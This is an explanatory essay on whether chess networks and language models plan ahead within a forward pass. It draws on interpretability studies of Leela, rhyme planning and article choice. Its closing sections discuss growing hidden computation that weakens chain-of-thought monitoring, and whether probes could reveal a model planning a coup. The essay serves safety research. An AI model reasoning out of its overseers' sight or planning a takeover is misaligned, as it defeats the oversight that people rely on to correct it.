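OpenAI's o3 rarely chose an illegal move, but it often failed to give its answer in the required form. Qwen3-8B-Chess, which Liu and colleagues had trained further on chess, had the opposite problem. It seemed able to apply the rules when it could pick from a list, but almost a third of its moves were illegal without one. A model that can't identify the legal moves in the current position is unlikely to look ahead reliably. Maia-1100, a small network that imitates human players rated about 1100, ranked first.

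Google and the data-science platform Kaggle have run public contests between language models in their Game Arena since August 2025. According to the news site Chessdom, the models received only text, had no tools, and got no help checking whether their moves were legal. o3 won the first exhibition tournament against seven other models. The permanent ranking uses many more games, and every model plays every other. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models at the end of 2026.

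Google also says that the Gemini 3 models' written reasoning refers to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, which are features of a position rather than lines of play. Written reasoning also takes many forward passes, so better play from it would not show whether any single pass looks ahead.

### The missing experiment

Jenner and colleagues used patching and probes to look for future moves in Leela, but nobody appears to have done the same in a network trained on move sequences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves spatial planning in language models to future work.

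*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator trained to mark the best move on a picture of the board. In one puzzle, it plays a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three. When the researchers added a bishop that allowed mate in one, it switched to that mate. They also removed pieces one at a time and found that its confidence in the sacrifice depended on the pieces needed for the later mate. These results fit both look-ahead and the detailed memory for tactics that p.b. describes.

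Testing a move-sequence network for look-ahead would first require one that solves puzzles a weaker network fails. Karvonen's networks are probably too weak, but Shen and colleagues have released models in a range of sizes. A small one could filter out the easy puzzles, and a large one could be tested on the rest. The large model should be a version trained without written search trees, so that any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

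The next step is to make a slightly different board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues could just put a piece on h6. With a language model that reads move sequences, researchers would have to change the earlier moves so that the piece reaches h6 legally, and a strange detour might lower the model's estimate of the players' skill. They could instead use Karvonen's method to edit the model's internal representation of the board directly, though this sometimes disturbs other pieces.

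Patching is harder too, because the network has no separate token for h4. The activations at one token can represent the whole board, so the researchers would need to change only the part that concerns h4. They would also have to choose the right token. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that some characters in a chess record carry little information about the board, so it uses only the activations at the full stops. A move takes several tokens to write, and the researchers should measure the effect before the first one, because part of the move is already chosen once the network has written "knight".

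The researchers should compare their probes with probes given only the present board and with probes on an untrained network. They should also patch in directions unrelated to the future move. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (undated) shows why. In the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, patching along a direction for pinned pieces changed the network's evaluation, but control tests, including one with a direction for a broader concept, weakened the case that the effect was specific to pins.

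If such a network showed the same signs as Leela, look-ahead would not depend on seeing the board, on two-way attention or on learning from a search. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because existing move-sequence networks differ from Leela in all of these ways at once. To find the cause, researchers could train four networks of the same size on the same positions:

| Network | Input | Attention | Learns to predict | Change from the row above |
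|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Board | To all tokens | Search visit counts | None; this is the Leela-like baseline |
| 2 | Board | To earlier tokens only | Search visit counts | Direction of attention |
| 3 | Moves so far | To earlier tokens only | Search visit counts | Input |
| 4 | Moves so far | To earlier tokens only | The move a human played | Training signal |

If the second network showed signs of look-ahead and the third did not, the likely cause would be that the third also has to reconstruct the board. Giving the third network more layers would then test whether it had too few to do both.

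## Do the chess and Go results support extrapolating from small puzzles to language models?

The argument for extrapolating is simple. Small networks learned to plan on trees and Sokoban levels, and a much larger network learned something similar in chess. Language models are larger still, so they probably plan within a forward pass too. But "plan" can stand for any of five claims about a network:

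1. It represents future steps, such as the rook's arrival on h4 in the knight puzzle.
2. It uses those representations to choose its present step.
3. It compares alternatives and chooses between them by where they lead.
4. It does this with a procedure that also works on new cases, rather than with a separate rule for each familiar pattern.
5. The procedure serves an objective that the network explicitly represents.

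Look-ahead means representing future steps and using them. Learned search also requires comparing alternatives, and a mesa-optimizer needs an explicit objective as well. Each claim needs its own evidence, so someone can accept that language models look ahead and still doubt that they search.

### What chess adds to the puzzles

Leela is evidence that planning is not limited to tiny networks or to tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve. The puzzle results alone could not rule out either limit. Jenner and colleagues note that Leela is about the size of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and like most language models it is a transformer.

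*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a sceptical argument that a system can't reason in a principled way on its own if it takes the same time to produce every token. The chess results weaken this argument, because Leela also does a fixed amount of computation for every move, however hard the position is. Its look-ahead is short and unreliable, but a fixed number of layers is evidently enough to consider a few future moves. This is evidence against the claim that planning in one forward pass is impossible, but weaker evidence against the claim that it is possible but rare.

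The methods carried over as well. Jenner had expected to need new techniques, but the team relied mostly on patching and probing. Jenner recalls in the team's post that decent evidence of look-ahead was surprisingly easy to find without understanding much about Leela's algorithms. The same tools should detect look-ahead in a language model if researchers know which future step to look for and roughly where the model stores it. This makes the experiments worth running, but it doesn't make a positive result more likely.

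### How much the differences matter

Leela learned from the output of a search, so its training targets included the results of looking ahead in every position. Language models first learn to predict text. This difference is only a moderate reason not to extrapolate. The Sokoban agents learned to plan from rewards alone, so a network can learn to plan without training on a search program's output. Text also contains the results of planning. For example, a poet often knows the rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it.

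However, predicting text puts little pressure on a model to plan well. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a bad plan has no consequences for a model in training. If the model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model only has to predict the noun. They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may create more pressure to plan. If they are right, the weak pressure from text prediction matters less for models with a lot of such training.

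Chess rewards look-ahead more than most text does, because most words in a paragraph don't depend much on what comes ten words later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on three language models to predict the token that the model would produce some distance ahead in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. A model could still have a looser plan, such as a topic or the shape of an argument, which this test would miss. But the result is a strong reason not to assume that models usually look ahead to specific words. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where later steps constrain earlier ones, such as writing a proof or a program.

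Leela's network has a position for each of the board's 64 squares, where it can represent future moves. Every network with strong evidence of look-ahead has a similar structure. The tree transformer has a position for each edge, and the Sokoban agents have a grid of activations that matches the board. A language model writing a new sentence has no position for a word it hasn't written. To plan that word in advance, it would have to store it somewhere else, such as at the end of the previous line. This makes planning harder for researchers to find, and perhaps harder for the model to learn. The difference should shrink when the prompt already lists the possible steps, as in a route-finding problem.

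Filtering the puzzles doesn't affect the claim that look-ahead exists, since one clear case is enough to establish that. But it greatly affects any claim about how often look-ahead matters, so the filter is relevant to what language models usually do, though not to whether they can look ahead.

Finally, heuristics sometimes override Leela's look-ahead. This makes language models' behaviour harder to predict if they learn to look ahead, but it doesn't make them less likely to learn it. Sandmann and colleagues point out that one training objective produced both the look-ahead and the bias that overrides it. They ask whether training of this kind can produce models that reliably prefer a computed answer to a familiar-looking one. Language models learn to predict text with the same kind of loss, so anyone who expects them to look ahead because Leela does should also expect heuristics to override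 that look-ahead sometimes.

### How far one finding should move an opinion

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these differences limit the effect of the chess result. Suppose there are only two views. On the general view, $G$, networks learn search wherever it pays. On the other, $C$, chess is special. Let the evidence $E$ be that a chess network looks ahead. Someone who holds $G$ would have expected this with a probability of, say, 90%. Someone who holds $C$ would also have thought it fairly likely, perhaps 60%, because the features that make chess special are the ones that favour look-ahead there. Bayes' rule gives

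$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(C)} = 1.5 \times \frac{P(G)}{P(C)}$$

Someone who began with equal confidence in both views should now give $G$ a probability of 60%, and someone who began at 20% should move to about 27%.

Finding look-ahead in Leela supports the general view only mildly, because chess favours look-ahead so strongly. Its absence would have been more informative, and a serious problem for that view. The factor would have been $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, and the first person's probability would have dropped from 50% to 20%.

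The calculation also takes for granted that Leela looks ahead, which p.b. disputes. Suppose the experiments would come out as they did with a probability of 95% if Leela looks ahead, and 30% if it only recognises long patterns. The factor is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.885}{0.69} \approx 1.28$$

and the person who started at 50% ends at 56%.

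The Go result shifts the odds the other way. In the only close study of a Go network, Du looked for step-by-step reading of ladders and found a shortcut. Ladders have an unusually easy shortcut, so this result was fairly likely on either view. If it was 60% likely on $G$ and 80% likely on $C$, it multiplies the odds of $G$ over $C$ by 0.75. Combined with the factor of 1.28 from chess, that gives 0.96, so the person's odds barely change.

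The estimate is rough and would change with different numbers. But it is hard to find plausible numbers for which the game results should change an open-minded person's view very much. The results are also mainly about look-ahead. Chess and Go have not yet produced clear findings about comparing outcomes or pursuing an explicit objective. A larger change of opinion would require evidence that is much more likely under one view than the other, and the obvious place to look for it is in language models themselves.

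### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these features, the model often ended the second line with "habit" instead and wrote different words leading up to it. When they inserted features for "green", it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

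This closely resembles the knight puzzle. The rhyme word corresponds to the rook's mate, and the words before it correspond to the sacrifice that makes the mate possible. The interventions even redirected the model to a different future word, which nobody has managed with Leela's future moves. But as Maar and colleagues note, the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce.

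Two of the follow-up studies distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a model represents a later word, and this representation causes it to write that word when it gets there. In backward planning, the representation also influences the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" with or without that representation. Only backward planning is look-ahead in the sense used for chess, because it involves a future step helping to choose the present one.

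Maar and colleagues looked for both in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, and added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. In one example, a model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to rhyme with "wing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

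To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to complete what was left. If the remaining words lead up to the rhyme, the model should find a word with the right sound more often than chance, and every model did. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious. They studied Qwen-3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and also steered them towards new rhymes. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to it didn't fit the new rhyme any better, since a steered model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original line as from the line it had written while steered. They found forward planning, but no strong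 sign of backward planning.

The two studies' results may conflict less than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues removed only the last word, so their test can't distinguish a plan for the whole line from a phrase prepared one or two words in advance. In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen did find features that prepare short phrases, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". In the model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, two attention heads carry much of the information about the rhyme, but they mostly affect word choice near the end of the line.

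### Looking back or looking ahead?

Another problem is that steering at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan. A model that only looks back for the required sound when it reaches the end of the second line would still be affected by changes to the activations at "fright". That effect would be as unsurprising as the effect of overwriting the altered square h6 in the knight puzzle, where the informative square was h4.

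The closest equivalent of h4 in a couplet is the line break, which contains no information about the rhyme unless the model puts it there. Ma and Rui tested it in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Using probes, they could often read the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. They also replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It had little or no effect in all the other models, although doing the same at the last word of the first line worked well in most of them.

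So most of these models have information about the rhyme at the line break but don't depend on it there. Probes alone would have suggested that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the line break.

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme to the line break. Replacing only what these heads copied from the end of the first line switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of overwriting everything. Their role resembles that of head L12H12 in Leela. But the main patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, and the activations at the line break may represent the sound "-ight" rather than a particular word such as "night". In that case, the model has only copied the first line's ending sound to the line break and has not yet chosen a future word.

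### One word ahead

The most convincing case of backward planning is also the shortest, reaching only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model must have some information about the noun to choose correctly between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

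In this model, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely where a model had correctly chosen it, and amplifying them made "an" more likely where a model had got the article wrong. The features hardly affected cases where the answer was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default. The models may have learned "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is less plausible for their similar behavior when choosing between "is" and "are" before a number they had to calculate.

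The evidence for look-ahead over longer distances is weaker. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two language models generated random samples one after another. Their activations predicted later samples, but much less accurately as the distance grew. The predictions improved as more samples accumulated, and for one model they became almost perfect. This may reflect how predictable the sequence was more than any planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could easily predict the future outputs of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, although the task requires no plan.

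The table compares the three kinds of network on each claim.

| Claim | Puzzle networks | Chess and Go networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents future steps | Shown on trees and in Sokoban | Good evidence for the 3rd move in selected chess puzzles, little by the 7th; not found in Go ladders | Shown for rhymes and for the noun after "a" or "an"; no sign of specific words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text |
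| Uses them for the present step | Shown by interventions | Likely in many selected chess puzzles, especially sacrifices | Shown for the next word and some short phrases; a few examples over a whole line |
| Compares alternatives by where they lead | Partly in Sokoban, where routes compete; not on trees | Two lines side by side in some chess positions; no comparison of outcomes shown | Not shown |
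| Works on new cases | Shown within each task, including larger Sokoban boards | Disputed in chess; Go networks misjudge ring-shaped groups | Different mechanisms for different tasks |
| Serves an explicit objective | Arguable in Sokoban | Not shown | Not shown |

For look-ahead, the chess results reasonably support extrapolating from small puzzles to language models. For the other claims, the evidence from the larger chess and Go networks is weaker than the evidence from small Sokoban networks, so it doesn't confirm what the Sokoban results suggested. This is partly because large networks are harder to analyze, so they may compare outcomes without anyone having detected it.

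The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is weak evidence that the language model compares alternatives, because lowering the probability of one candidate always raises the probability of others. The same weakness applies to the chess positions in which damage to one line made Leela favour another.

### A bag of heuristics

Some researchers doubt that language models learn general procedures. They think a network is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules whose combined outputs usually give the right answer. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge some support for this view from earlier research, which found that networks with residual streams tended to add up the results of many shallow computations.

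The best-known example is arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of several language models that do simple sums. They found individual neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fit it. Together, these neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers found neither a general method nor a store of memorised answers.

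This is a problem for the view that networks learn a general procedure whenever it would be useful. Addition has a short, exact procedure, and text contains many examples of it. If language models don't learn to carry it out in a single forward pass, we shouldn't assume that they learn tree search, which is harder to fit into a fixed number of layers and less often useful for predicting text.

But a bag of heuristics can contain look-ahead. The mechanism that chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming is a narrow rule, but it uses a future word to choose the present one. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to acquire "piecemeal planning abilities", learning to plan first where planning is common and reduces the training loss most, with no single mechanism behind all the cases. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the same model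 plans the answer to a question. Leela's look-ahead also varies with the kind of tactic. So if anything carries over from chess to language models, it is probably a collection of short-range look-ahead mechanisms, each for a certain kind of situation.

### Reasoning that stays inside the network

p.b. thought the question of whether transformers learn to calculate was crucial to whether language models could reach human abilities without a new breakthrough. But p.b. pointed out that results on Leela don't apply directly to language models, because they aren't limited to one forward pass. A language model can write out a search, as the chess model of Schultz and colleagues did, even if no single forward pass contains one. This makes internal search less important for what models can do, and it also makes training less likely to produce it.

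Internal search still matters, because developers read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down. This ability improves with some changes in architecture and as a model's perplexity falls, meaning it gets better at predicting text before any further training. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the correlation with perplexity. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

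These findings show that a growing amount of hidden computation takes place. They don't show that this computation is search, because better heuristics could also produce the improvement, just as they could produce Leela's rating. The trend agrees with the rhyme studies, in which larger models show more signs of planning, but a correlation with perplexity isn't enough to determine which of the five claims is becoming true.

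Architecture may matter more for the extrapolation. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. A looped network doesn't have to learn the same search step separately in every layer, and it is more like the Sokoban agents. If the report is right, the puzzle results are a better guide to such a model than to Leela or to the language models in the rhyme studies. None of those studies examined a looped model, and all used models well behind the strongest of late 2026.

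### Jenner's view of what this means for safety

Jenner's conclusions are modest. The preprint's "existence proof" was of complex algorithms in a network that nobody trained to demonstrate them, and it did not cover language models. Jenner told Filan that planning in a language model might look "pretty different" from the unusually clear signs of planning in Leela.

Much of the interest in learned search comes from the idea of a general procedure that can serve any goal. If a model contained one and stored the goal separately, researchers might be able to read or replace the goal. Jenner never expected to find this in Leela. In the post written with colleagues, Jenner attributes only about 10% of the project's motivation to finding out whether search arises naturally, and another 10% to having a simple example to study. Looking back, Jenner calls the results only mildly useful for AI safety.

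A reader of the post was more hopeful. If the methods worked on a future model that plans in the real world, researchers could read off the later actions that justify its present ones. They could then tell whether it was planning a coup, even if it had no explicit objective anywhere. Jenner accepted that an explicit objective might matter less than the post had suggested, but saw several obstacles:

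- For an AI system acting in the world, there may not be a single case where researchers know for certain why it did something.
- Chess has exact rules and clearly defined positions, so researchers know what a representation of a future position should contain. A model of the real world would be much messier.
- Even for Leela, the understanding is too shallow. Suppose someone asked whether Leela is really trying to win, or pursuing some other aim that usually coincides with winning. Jenner doesn't think the results so far could have told them, though with a lot more work on Leela it might be possible.
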